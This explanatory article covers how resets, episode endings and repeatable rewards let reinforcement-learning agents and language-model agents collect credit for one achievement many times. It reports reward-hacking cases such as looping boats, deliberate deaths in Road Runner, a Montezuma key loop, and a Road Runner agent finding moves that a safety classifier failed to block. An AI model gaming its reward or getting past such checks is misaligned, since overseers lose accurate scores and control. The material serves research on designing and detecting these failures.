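# How episode boundaries, resets and retries let one achievement be credited more than once

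## Episodes, resets, retries and how credit is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a code repository, and receives a number after each action. Training changes the agent so that the total goes up. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, also turn behaviour into numbers, usually for a published score. In both settings, a designer writes a rule that awards credit for something a computer can detect, such as a target hit, a test passed or an attempt that succeeds. One piece of real progress can trigger that rule several times. How often depends on the rules for ending a run, starting over and trying again.

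### A delivery game

In a simple example, a robot works in a store room, a corridor and an office, arranged in a row. Parcels A, B and C lie in the store room and together make up one order from the office. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring room, picks up a parcel or puts one down, and it can hold only one at a time. The state is a full description of the situation at a given moment, here the robot's room and the location of each parcel. The reward is the number that follows each action, which is 1 for putting a parcel down in the office and 0 for anything else. A policy is the rule the robot follows, which assigns to every state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Such a set-up is called a Markov decision process when the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

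An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting state to an end set by the environment's rules. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying each reward by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ = 0.9, and call the first action step 0. The robot picks up A, walks two rooms and puts A down in the office at step 3, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. It can then fetch B and put it down, which takes six more steps and adds 0.9⁹, about 0.387, or pick A up again and put it back, which takes two more steps and adds 0.9⁵, about 0.590. Delivering all three parcels yields 1.322 in total, only slightly more than the 1.319 from putting A down twice. A robot that lifts and replaces A for ever collects 3.837.

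### The return as a count of visits

The same thing can happen in any environment of this kind, and a rearrangement of the return makes the reason plain. At each step the robot is in some state s and takes some action a, and that pair fixes the expected reward R(s, a). The return adds these rewards in order of time. One can add the same numbers pair by pair instead: take each pair's reward once, and multiply it by the number of times the pair occurred, with each occurrence discounted by its date. Averaging over chance gives the value J of a policy π:

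J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

where F(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ], summed over all steps t.

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in s and takes a at step t, and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over runs of the policy. F is the discounted visit count, also commonly called the occupancy measure, as in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) states the identity in this form and builds its theory on the identity's linearity, which means that doubling the visits to a rewarded pair doubles that pair's contribution.

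At steps 3 and 5 of the delivery game, the robot is in the office holding A, with B and C still in the store room. The pair is the same at both steps, and the reward depends only on that pair, so the robot receives it both times. Discounting makes the second reward smaller but doesn't cancel it. To prevent the second reward, a designer has to end the episode, record the first delivery in the state, or penalize the robot for taking the parcel away again.

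Skalse and colleagues use the identity to study reward hacking, in which an agent does well on the reward it receives but badly on what the designer wanted. Their introduction gives the example of a boat that circles to collect power-ups instead of racing. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the first function but lower under the second. In sixteen steps without discounting, a robot that repeatedly lifts and replaces parcel A makes seven put-downs and delivers one parcel, while a robot that keeps delivering new parcels makes three put-downs and delivers three parcels. A reward for put-downs and a reward for new parcels therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, which makes the two rewards hackable.

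Such disagreements are hard to rule out. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions can avoid them only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them assigns every policy the same value. The proof covers finite environments and rewards that do not depend on earlier history. Even when two reward functions can disagree, hacking may not occur in practice, because training may never find the bad policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to a companion theorem about finite sets of policies, but the visit-count identity is unchanged.

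### How runs end and begin again

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes an open-source library of the same name that gives researchers a standard way to connect agents to environments. Its "reset" command puts the environment into a starting state and opens an episode, and its "step" command carries out one action. An episode terminates when it reaches a state that ends it, as when the robot falls down a stairwell or completes the order. It is truncated when something external ends it, usually a time limit.

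A learning algorithm counts all reward after termination as zero, but after truncation it fills in an estimate of what the agent would still have earned. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, a car may cross the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the finish only truncates the episode, the car should drive as though the race continued.

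Changing when an episode ends can reverse which behaviour is best. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a two-state puzzle. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every further step. With a limit of T steps and no discounting, a jump at step k earns 1 − (T − k), so the agent should wait until the last step to jump, for a return of 1. Without a limit, a jump earns 1 − γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is negative for any γ above one half, so the agent should never jump.

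Theorists usually model termination as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives no reward, so the visit-count formula still holds. But a termination rule has to fit the task. If the delivery game ended when the first parcel reached the office, the lifting trick would earn no reward, but B and C would never arrive. If the game ended only when the whole order had arrived, the robot could leave C in the store room and keep lifting A.

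A reset returns the environment, and sometimes the agent's memory, to a starting state. The parcels go back to the store room, the sum returns to zero, and the robot can earn a point for A that it already earned in the previous episode. Designers normally want this in training because the agent learns by practising from similar starts, and nobody counts the same parcel in a new episode as a new parcel.

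Benchmarks count in attempts, where an attempt is one scored run at a task and a retry is another attempt at the same task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls an attempt a "trial" and advises evaluators to start each one from a clean environment. An attempt is often a single episode, but if the rules let an agent restart a game within an attempt, one score covers several episodes.

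### Events and achievements

An event is an occurrence that the scoring rule detects and credits. An achievement is what the designer wants the score to measure, such as clearing a level or fixing a bug, and several events may record the same achievement. Credit is double-counted when the rule gives it more than once for what the score is meant to count as one achievement.

What counts as a separate achievement depends on the purpose of the task. A delivery robot should earn a point for every parcel, even if the parcels are identical and follow the same route to the same desk. A maze solver should not earn a point each time it crosses the same doorway, because going back and forth brings it no nearer the exit. But a security robot in the same building should earn credit for passing through that doorway every night, because that is what patrolling requires.

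Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe several goals for a robot that helps patients. The robot might earn a reward once for each request it answers in time. It might also earn one for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, with a penalty if it fails to prevent a second pill in that period. In the pill example, the number of pills swallowed is a poor guide to the number of achievements, and the reward rule has to take time into account. Other goals matter only the first time they are achieved.

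Rewards like these depend on history, so a function of the current state and action cannot express them unless the state contains that history. Thiébaux and colleagues give a minimal example with two states, one where a condition is false and one where it is true. Once in the second state, the agent may stay or go back. The designer wants to reward only the first time the condition becomes true. If the agent instead received a reward of 1 whenever it was in the second state, then with a discount factor of 0.9, arriving and staying would earn a discounted total of 10 instead of the intended 1. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the condition has already held fixes this. The two states become four, and only the one that represents the first arrival carries a reward.

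In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish what the designer wants from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They prove that no reward without memory can exactly express some of the things a designer might want. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every fixed policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal also makes the rejected one optimal. A suitable reward does exist in this example if the designer requires only that each acceptable policy score higher than the rejected one. The form of the reward can therefore cause a mismatch between score and purpose, even when the designer has thought carefully about the task.

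### One log, three scores

Suppose the delivery robot runs for twenty steps. It puts A down in the office, lifts it and puts it down again. It fetches B and does the same, then fetches C and puts it down once, which completes the order. Three designers read the log of this run.

| Counting rule | What earns a point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By event | Each put-down in the office | 5 |
| By parcel | The first arrival of each parcel | 3 |
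| By order | The arrival of all three parcels | 1 |

Any of these can be the right score. An engineer testing the gripper wants 5, since each put-down is a separate trial of the mechanism. A courier firm that charges by the parcel wants 3, because two of the 5 points are double-counted for its purposes. A customer who cannot use the parts separately wants 1, and for that customer even a score of 3 counts one achievement three times. However, the strictest rule gives a robot that brings two of the three parcels the same zero as one that never leaves the store room. For this reason, Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components.

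*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two runs by language-model agents on a text-based household task, in which the agent had to find two spray bottles and put them in the toilet. One agent placed a bottle at step 10, then took the same bottle out and put it back three times, and failed when the run reached 50 steps. The other placed two different bottles and succeeded at step 15. If every placement counts, the failed run scores 4 and the successful run scores 2. If only distinct bottles count, the scores are 1 and 2, and if only completed tasks count, they are 0 and 1.

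Some recent training methods build the distinction into the reward. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) break a task into conditions and have a language model mark the steps at which the agent establishes, breaks or repairs each one. Establishing a condition that already holds doesn't change the record and earns no reward. Someone must still define the conditions well. Chen and colleagues warn that the definitions must distinguish legitimate progress from the undoing of earlier progress, and a program cannot tell the two apart from the events alone. For example, taking a bottle out of a cabinet is progress if the bottle belongs elsewhere, but it undoes progress if the cabinet was the bottle's destination.

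### Where repetition enters

Repeated credit can arise within an episode, across episodes or attempts, and across scored items.

Within an episode, the agent may return to a rewarded state, as the robot does with parcel A, or collect the reward again without repeating anything. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns agents that work from images, considers a reward equal to the agent's total progress so far, given at every step. A subgoal that the agent completes at step 3 of 20 and keeps intact then earns its share eighteen times. In terms of visit counts, each step spent waiting in a good state is another visit to it. The practical effect can be moderate. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives failed runs some credit where they match a successful run, but only for matches further along than any already credited. Removing that restriction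 lowered overall success by 3.6 points, to 90.1.

A reset lets an agent earn the same credit again in a new episode or attempt, so the score depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at one task and three succeed. Averaging the results gives 0.6, requiring at least one success (the idea behind the measure pass@k) gives 1, and requiring success every time gives 0. The three successes are good evidence of reliability, but the agent has still solved only one task. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to choose a way of combining results that suits what they intend to measure, and to document it.

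One achievement can satisfy several checks at once. For example, a programmer or coding agent may make six failing tests pass by correcting one faulty line. In common practice, as Anthropic describes it, a task can have several graders, each with several checks, and an evaluator may require all of them to pass or may add up weighted scores. The correction counts as one success if all the tests must pass, but if each test is worth the same number of points, it scores six times as much as an equally difficult repair that only one test covers.

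## Points that can be collected again within one episode

The delivery robot that lifts parcel A and puts it down again is in a loop, a sequence of actions that earns a reward and brings the agent back to where it can earn the same reward again. The robot itself undoes the rewarded event. In many video games, the environment restores the source of the reward instead, as when a target pops back up, a dead enemy returns, or a key reappears in the room where the player found it. Neither case involves a reset, so all the points count toward the return of a single episode.

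### When a loop beats finishing

An agent in a loop gives up, or at least puts off, whatever else it could earn. Let V be the value of going on with the task, k the number of steps in one lap of the loop, and c the discounted reward from one lap. Running one lap and then going on yields c + γᵏV, because the lap delays everything else by k steps. That is more than V when

c / (1 − γᵏ) > V.

The left-hand side is also the discounted total from running the loop forever. So if the first lap is worthwhile, every later lap is too, as long as each lap leaves the rest of the situation unchanged and the reward keeps reappearing.

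Suppose the robot has just put A down in the office for the first time, and the episode will end when the order is complete. Each lap of the lifting loop takes two steps and gives a reward of 1 on the second, so at γ = 0.9 repeating the loop forever has a discounted return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. Fetching B takes six steps and fetching C another six, for a discounted return of 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹¹, or about 0.90. A designer could add a bonus for completing the order, but because it would come on the twelfth step, it would have to exceed 12.2 to make finishing better than looping.

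| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of delivering B and C | Bonus needed to beat the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.22 | 0.41 | 21.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| 0.95 | 9.74 | 1.34 | 14.8 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 1.85 | 53.5 |
| 0.999 | 499.75 | 1.98 | 503.3 |

The required bonus rises at both ends of the table because hundreds of future laps count at nearly full value when the discount factor is high, and a bonus twelve steps away counts for very little when it is low. The required bonus is smallest at a discount factor of about 0.91, but even there it is above 12, while each parcel is worth only 1.

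A slower loop is worth less, but a delay that makes looping worth less than going on at one discount factor may not do so at another. If the office accepted A again only after a delay, so that each lap took 20 steps, the loop would be worth 0.15 at γ = 0.9, less than the 0.90 from going on. At γ = 0.99, it would be worth 4.54, more than the 1.85 from going on.

With a time limit and no discounting, a completion bonus cannot remove the loop. If 100 steps remain, the robot can lift and replace A for 88 of them, which earns 44 points, and use the last 12 to deliver B and C and collect the bonus. As in the two-state puzzle of Pardo and colleagues, waiting does not reduce the final reward, so the best policy finishes as late as possible.

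A penalty on every step discourages delay, but it also applies to the intended work. A lap of the loop earns 1 point in two steps, so the penalty must exceed 0.5 per step to make looping a net loss. A delivery earns 1 point in six steps, so any penalty above one sixth per step makes it a net loss too. If the penalty is high enough to stop the loop, the completion bonus must make up for the losses on deliveries.

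### CoastRunners and Boat Race

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on that score, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in the blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

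It also scored more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally. This second comparison is more relevant to the loop condition, because human players may have missed targets. The post gives no raw scores or lap times, so the margin over a perfect ordinary race is unknown.

Whether the agent's points were double-counted depends on what the score was for. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that a researcher who uses a game only to compare learning algorithms need not care whether the agent exploits a loophole, since the algorithm did maximize the score it received. But OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. Hitting the same target a fifth time brings the agent no closer to finishing. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as rewards meant to guide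 the agent towards the finish, which changed the best policy because they were not "potential-based" (explained in a later section).

As remedies, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. These would replace or supplement the score, but none would stop a target from awarding points twice. Clark and Amodei warned that a reward inferred from other games could also be wrong.

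*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the problem called Boat Race. The board, reproduced in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), is a ring of eight cells with arrows on every second one. Over 100 steps, the agent gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. A separate measure, hidden from the agent, records net clockwise movement.

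Driving round the ring yields +2 on an arrow, −1 on the next cell, +2 on the next arrow, and so on. Stepping on and off a single arrow yields the same sequence, so the two tie at every discount factor, and each earns 50 points in 100 steps. The loop therefore fails the loop condition, which requires it to earn strictly more. Still, both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested, A2C and Rainbow, ended up stepping back and forth instead of racing. A likely reason is that the loop requires the right action in only two cells, compared with eight for a lap.

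Language models also collect the same points repeatedly. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the game into text and trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All four converged on the loop. The two largest earned about 22 points, with hidden scores near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps without any training on the game and earned 24 points, with a hidden score of 48. GPT-5-mini, also untrained on the game, started looping late in a run. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, then continued to do so.

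Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the trained models settled on the loop before they ever tried a full lap. That may explain why the models found the loop first, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Either behaviour can earn at most 25 points in Çağatan and Zhao's 50-step evaluations, so the reward alone would not have favoured laps even if a model had discovered them.

### Two loops in Q\*bert

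In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to complete each level. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies of a policy, lets each play one episode, and forms the next policy from a weighted average of the best 50. It ranks the copies by their total undiscounted score in episodes of up to 25,000 steps, so points scored late in an episode count as much as points scored early.

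Chrabaszcz and colleagues let an episode continue after the agent lost a life, because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, and the points for killing it were enough to earn an extra life. The agent repeated this over and over, losing one life and gaining one each time while its score rose.

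Ending the episode at the first death would have stopped this loop, but it would also have ruled out any legitimate strategy that sacrifices a life. The loop stays on one level, unlike a trick in the game Road Runner, where an agent dies to replay an earlier stretch. The points for the second and later kills are double-counted if the score is meant to measure progress through the levels, but not if it is meant to measure skill at killing enemies.

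A second agent found a fault in the game. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in what looked like a random order. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the agent gained close to a million points before the episode ended. The same policy scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, which differed only in how the game began.

This split makes the average misleading. The best of the three Q\*bert training runs has a mean score of 263,242 and a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two have means of 16,673 and 5,137. Eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would produce about that mean and spread, so the average is typical of neither group. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the fault, so it is unclear whether the game was crediting the completed level many times, which would be double counting, or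 awarding points for nothing.

Scoring repeatedly from a target that comes back can be legitimate. In Space Invaders, a mother ship crosses the top of the screen at intervals, and the best agent hit it every time. Each ship is a new target, and the game is about shooting down ships. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and collected points for each new arrival. That looks more like farming points, but the enemies are also real obstacles.

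### Keys in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a clearer test because the same object appears both in a loop that double-counts and in a strategy that does not. The player explores a pyramid of rooms, avoiding traps and collecting keys, which matter because they open doors. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the first level has 24 rooms and four keys. To finish it, the player has to collect at least three of the keys, save two of them until the third-to-last room, and visit at least 15 rooms.

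In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) searched the game with 128 copies running at once, in four groups of 32. Each copy plays short bursts of largely random actions. When one loses a life, the algorithm replaces it with a clone of the highest-scoring survivor in its group, breaking ties in favour of unfamiliar situations. At intervals, it also moves a whole group to its leader's position, and moves groups that have fallen behind to the position of the best copy overall. A loop is especially harmful to such a search because a copy that keeps scoring becomes the leader, and its clones soon take over the population.

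The search found a previously undocumented loop of this kind. The middle room of each level has a rope beside a platform patrolled by a rolling skull. If the player jumps from the rope and touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, as though the player had used it. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can go back for it and repeat this indefinitely. Mhammedi and Cohan treat this as a bug and discard every copy that does it.

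Mhammedi and Cohan call the reappearing key a feature of the game and do not discard policies that wait for it. They note that some levels cannot be completed without taking the key several times. After the search, they trained policies on the best routes it had found, and some of the highest-scoring policies moved back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key returned. This avoided the trip to keys in distant rooms and sometimes let the policies complete levels faster.

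Both behaviours involve repeatedly picking up the same key in the same room, but they leave the level in different states. After a lap of the middle-room loop, the key is gone, no door has opened and the player is no nearer the exit, so the player has earned points for using a key to no effect. A player who waits for the key and then opens another door with it has permanently changed the level. The second key lets the player do something that the first did not, so it deserves its own credit. A rule that rewarded only the first pickup would withhold that credit, which is a problem for once-only rewards.

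Mhammedi and Cohan do not report how many of the keys their policies waited for were used to open a door, and any surplus keys would be hard to defend as separate achievements. A researcher can accept the waiting when reading the score as progress through the levels, since a door is open whichever key opened it, but should be more careful when using the score to measure how widely an agent explores. The trained policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best run reached 263,111. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute the especially high scores partly to waiting by the first room.

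### Patching one loop at a time

To block the middle-room loop, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that runs whenever a copy of the game receives points. It first compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored images of the middle room from different levels. If they match, it checks the last four frames for a burst of movement near the rope, which indicates a player jumping off. If both checks succeed, the algorithm treats the copy as dead and replaces it with a clone of the current leader.

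With the patch, the search continued past the loop and reached an average of 98,249 points. How much the detector contributed is unknown, because Mhammedi and Cohan did not publish a comparison without it. They describe using it only in the search. The later training uses the game's original rewards, and the only loop they describe checking for in the final evaluation is a different one.

That other loop is in the treasure room, the last room before the next level, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. The game normally moves the player on after a short time, but a bug lets the player stay indefinitely by performing a particular sequence of actions. An earlier search method, introduced in *Go-Explore* (2019), often found this bug. Of 100 runs, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. The researchers removed these routes before training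 policies on the rest.

Mhammedi and Cohan instead discard any evaluation run with at least 30 rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row. The rule is easy to apply, but it allows up to 29 gems in a row, and any different reward restarts the count. Discarding a run also differs from scoring it without the extra points. If a policy often enters the loop, the published average covers only its other runs.

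*First return, then explore* (2020) describes two more repairs to this game. The score rolls over at a million points, and the software counted this as a penalty of a million until the researchers corrected the error. Another bug keeps a player on the last life from leaving the treasure room. One version of their agent often arrived there on its last life, because it had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance. For that version, the researchers ended each episode at the first death.

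The main weakness of a hand-written detector is that no one can write it until someone has found the loop. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent that scored 74,500 points, and Mhammedi and Cohan credit them with documenting the reappearing key, which is half of the middle-room loop. The other half remained undocumented until 2026, although the game was a standard test of exploration throughout. No one knows whether agents exploited the loop in the meantime. A general rule against repeated pickups would not have required the discovery, but it would also have penalized policies that wait for a key they need. The hand-written detector avoids that mistake because it checks for a specific room and jump.

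Deliberate searches can help discover loops. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started with ten Boat Race policies that drove proper laps after being trained on true progress. They then adjusted each policy's network in small steps, changing its behaviour as much as possible while holding the visible reward roughly steady. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, with no net progress. The researchers did not have to specify this loop in advance, but they needed the hidden measure of progress to see that these three policies had stopped racing. The other seven searches did not reach a two-cell loop.

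## Ending an episode in order to start again

An agent can collect the same reward repeatedly within an episode only if something makes that reward available again, whereas a reset restores every reward at once. If the agent can trigger a reset, and the rewards it collects afterwards still count toward its total, it may do better by ending an episode early than by finishing it.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

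In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote chases along a desert road. According to *OCAtari* (2023), the player starts with three lives and scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote. The player loses a life if the coyote catches the bird or if the bird hits a hazard such as a truck or a land mine.

Agents trained on the score discovered that if the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of level 1. They could collect more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master, so they learned to die on purpose. The episode continues after the death and the score isn't reset, so points from both passes over the same stretch of road count toward one return. If the score is supposed to measure progress through the game, the agent is credited twice for the same progress.

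Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent the trick by classing any death on level 1 as a catastrophe and blocking the moves that led to it. For four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of the game, which was slowed down to make this possible. Whenever the agent chose a move that would get it killed, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of the training, which ran at full speed.

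An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waiting there for the coyote. The agent looks different there than it does on the road, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't block the fatal moves.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 for an agent without supervision. In another comparison, nobody blocked the agent, but the penalty for each death was 15,000 points more than the best score any agent had achieved. The agent still died occasionally, although dying could never be worthwhile under that rule. In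 a parallel experiment with the game Pong, the researchers found that such relapses happen because an agent that has stopped making a mistake gradually forgets what it learned about the penalty.

The agent could still earn points by replaying level 1, because the Blocker did not remove that reward. It therefore stood to gain from any fatal move the Blocker failed to recognize, and its trial and error was in effect a search for such a move.

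### When restarting pays

Suppose a game has two levels. Level 1 gives 10 points at step 10, and level 2 gives 20 more at step 100 and ends the game. One agent finishes both levels. Another ends the episode as soon as it has the first 10 points. In either case the environment resets and a new episode begins. The discount factor is 0.99. (Steps count from 1 here instead of 0, which scales all the discounted values equally and changes no comparison.)

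| What the score adds up | Finishing | Restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Points per episode | 30 | 10 |
| Points per step | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Discounted points, stopping at the end of the episode | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Discounted points, continuing across resets | 25.8 | 94.6 |

Within one episode, finishing is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 10 + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 20, or about 16.4, and restarting is worth only the first term, about 9.0. If the learner wrongly carries value across the reset, each ending brings its points plus the value of a fresh start. The value V of always restarting then satisfies

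V = 0.99¹⁰ × (10 + V),

which gives V = 9.04 / (1 − 0.904), or about 94.6. The same calculation for finishing gives 16.4 / (1 − 0.366), or about 25.8. Level 2 would have to give about 139 points instead of 20 to make finishing the better choice.

More generally, let A be the discounted reward from a short run of a steps, and F the discounted reward from a full run of f steps. If the learner handles the ending correctly, the short run is better only when A > F. If it carries value across resets, the short run is better when

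A / (1 − γᵃ) > F / (1 − γᶠ).

This is the loop condition with a whole episode in place of one lap. As γ approaches 1, multiplying either side by (1 − γ) gives the points per step, so a learner that carries value across resets comes close to maximizing points per step.

A correctly handled ending removes the incentive to restart, but an agent may still benefit from ending the episode. When the rest of the episode has negative value, A is larger than F, and the best policy is to end it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that negative rewards lead an agent to end the episode as quickly as it can. Conversely, positive rewards can encourage an agent to prolong the episode, so a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score in Breakout, even though that reward contains no information about bricks.

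The Road Runner agents calculated correctly, because all of a player's lives share one score and points earned after a death still count. If the two-level game gave three lives with a shared score, an agent could play level 1, die, play it again, die, and then finish both levels for 50 points instead of 30. To prevent this, the designer has to change the scoring rule, because an agent that learns correctly will replay level 1 as long as doing so earns more points.

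### What a learner counts after the end

Whether a learner makes the mistake in the last row of the table depends on one detail of how it updates its estimates. Most algorithms don't wait for an episode to end. They keep an estimate v(s) of the reward still to come from each state s, and after each step they adjust the estimate for the state they have just left towards a target,

y = r + γ · v(s′),

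where r is the reward just received and s′ is the state reached. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the learner improves one estimate with the help of another.

At a termination, the target is just r. At a truncation, the learner still bootstraps from the last state the agent reached. The value of 94.6 results from using the first state of the next episode as s′ instead. Pardo and colleagues avoid this by never treating the jump from one episode's last state to the next episode's first as a transition the agent experienced.

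Treating a time limit as a termination causes the opposite error, too little credit for the future. Pardo and colleagues show this on a small grid with rewards of 50 and 20 in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes of three steps. The learner that counted nothing after the time limit always headed for the nearest goal, while the one that bootstrapped at the time limit headed for the 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. With bootstrapping, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps also learned to hop for at least a million steps.

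If the time limit is part of the task, the agent's observations should include the time remaining. With this information and a limit of 300 steps, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The extra distance counted towards its reward, and the episode reset before it fell. The robot isn't credited twice for anything, but it uses the episode boundary to avoid a consequence of its behaviour.

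In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once and reset each one when it fell or after 20 seconds. The learner could anticipate a fall from the robot's posture, but it could not predict a time-out from anything it observed. Rudin and colleagues had to modify the standard Gym interface to distinguish falls from time-outs, and found that popular training software ignored the difference. Towers and colleagues explain that Gymnasium, Gym's successor, now reports the two as separate signals. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured significant gains from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the limit, and complained that researchers often don't document whether they do this.

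A reset that the agent can neither trigger nor gain value from can even speed up learning. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) sent agents back to the start at random moments during training. The agents kept what they had learned and made no update at a reset. On a large open grid, moderately frequent resets helped them find the shortest route sooner by cutting off long detours, so that each success spread knowledge of the reward further back towards the start. In a task where a weak car must build up momentum to leave a valley, resets helped only when the valley was deep and only the goal gave a reward. Resets that came too often interrupted the car's run-up. In a cliff-walking task, agents trained with resets settled on the same route as those trained without them.

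### Carrying value across resets on purpose

Some researchers want the learner to count what happens after a reset. A robot that works all day, for example, may do more by moving fast and occasionally falling than by never falling. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, turned standard robot and Atari environments into tasks that never end, in which a reset is an ordinary event that carries a penalty. The penalty was 10 points when a simulated robot fell or flipped over, and 1 point when an Atari player lost a life.

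Agents trained this way earned higher rewards but were reset more often. When Wan and colleagues scored all agents on the endless version of each task, these agents did better than agents trained with the same algorithms in ordinary episodes. The extra credit is deserved if the score measures output over time, because every metre a robot runs after a fall is a new metre. In a game with fixed levels, the same rule would reward an agent for clearing level 1 repeatedly.

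Whether an agent benefits from restarting depends on the penalty for each reset. In the two-level example, the penalty would have to exceed about 7.7 points to make finishing better than restarting. Wan and colleagues found that a higher penalty led to fewer resets and sometimes to more reward, so the penalty affects how well an agent learns as well as what it should prefer. Choosing the penalty is hard. *RVI-SAC* (2024) reports that an earlier method fixed it at 100 for simulated robots, and proposes adjusting it automatically to control how often the agent reaches a state that ends the episode.

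In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), agents receive the game's points plus a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations. The learner counts future bonuses across a reset, but not future points. If the bonus stopped counting at game over, an agent would avoid risky manoeuvres that might reveal something new. If points counted across resets, an agent could find a reward near the start, deliberately get a game over, and repeat this endlessly. The bonus is safer because it shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a situation, while the game's points are worth the same every time.

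### Treating a lost life as the end

A simple way to discourage deliberate deaths is to treat each lost life as the end of a training episode. Mnih and colleagues introduced this in 2015 with DQN, the algorithm that made Atari games a standard test. In the two-level example, it replaces the carried value of 94.6 with 9.0, the value under a correct ending. A Road Runner agent trained this way gets no credit for the stretch it replays after dying, because those points belong to a different training episode.

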